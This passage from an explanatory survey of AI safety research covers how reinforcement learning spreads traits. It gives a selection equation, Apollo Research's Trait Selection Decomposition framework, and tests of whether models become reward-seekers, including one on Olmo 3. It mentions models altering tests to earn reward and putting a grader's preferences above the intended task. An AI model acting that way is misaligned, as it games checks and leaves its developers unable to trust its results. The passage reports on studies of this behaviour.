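where *x* is 1 if a rollout has the trait and 0 if not, *w* is the factor by which training reweights it, and *w̄* is the average factor. With weights of 2 and 1, this is 0.072/1.4, or about five points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in simulated GRPO training, where a trait was correlated with the quality of an action but did not enter the reward. The equation tracked the trait's rise closely. A trait that no rollout displayed could not spread at all.

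Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for reinforcement learning in general called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes quantitatively the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It aims to identify which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of penalising the traits. For outcome rewards, this would help distinguish a trait that earns reward, such as altering tests, from one that only accompanies success.

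Reward-seeking, in which a model puts its grader's preferences above the intended task, matters for the safety argument. To test for it, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained copies of a model on invented documents describing the preferences of the grader and of another authority, such as the users or the law. They did this at several stages of reinforcement learning and tracked whose preferences the model followed. vigji (2026) repeated the test on the openly documented Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find reward-seeking. This was a course project on one model, so it can't settle how common reward-seeking is, but it suggests that training on checkable answers doesn't always produce it.
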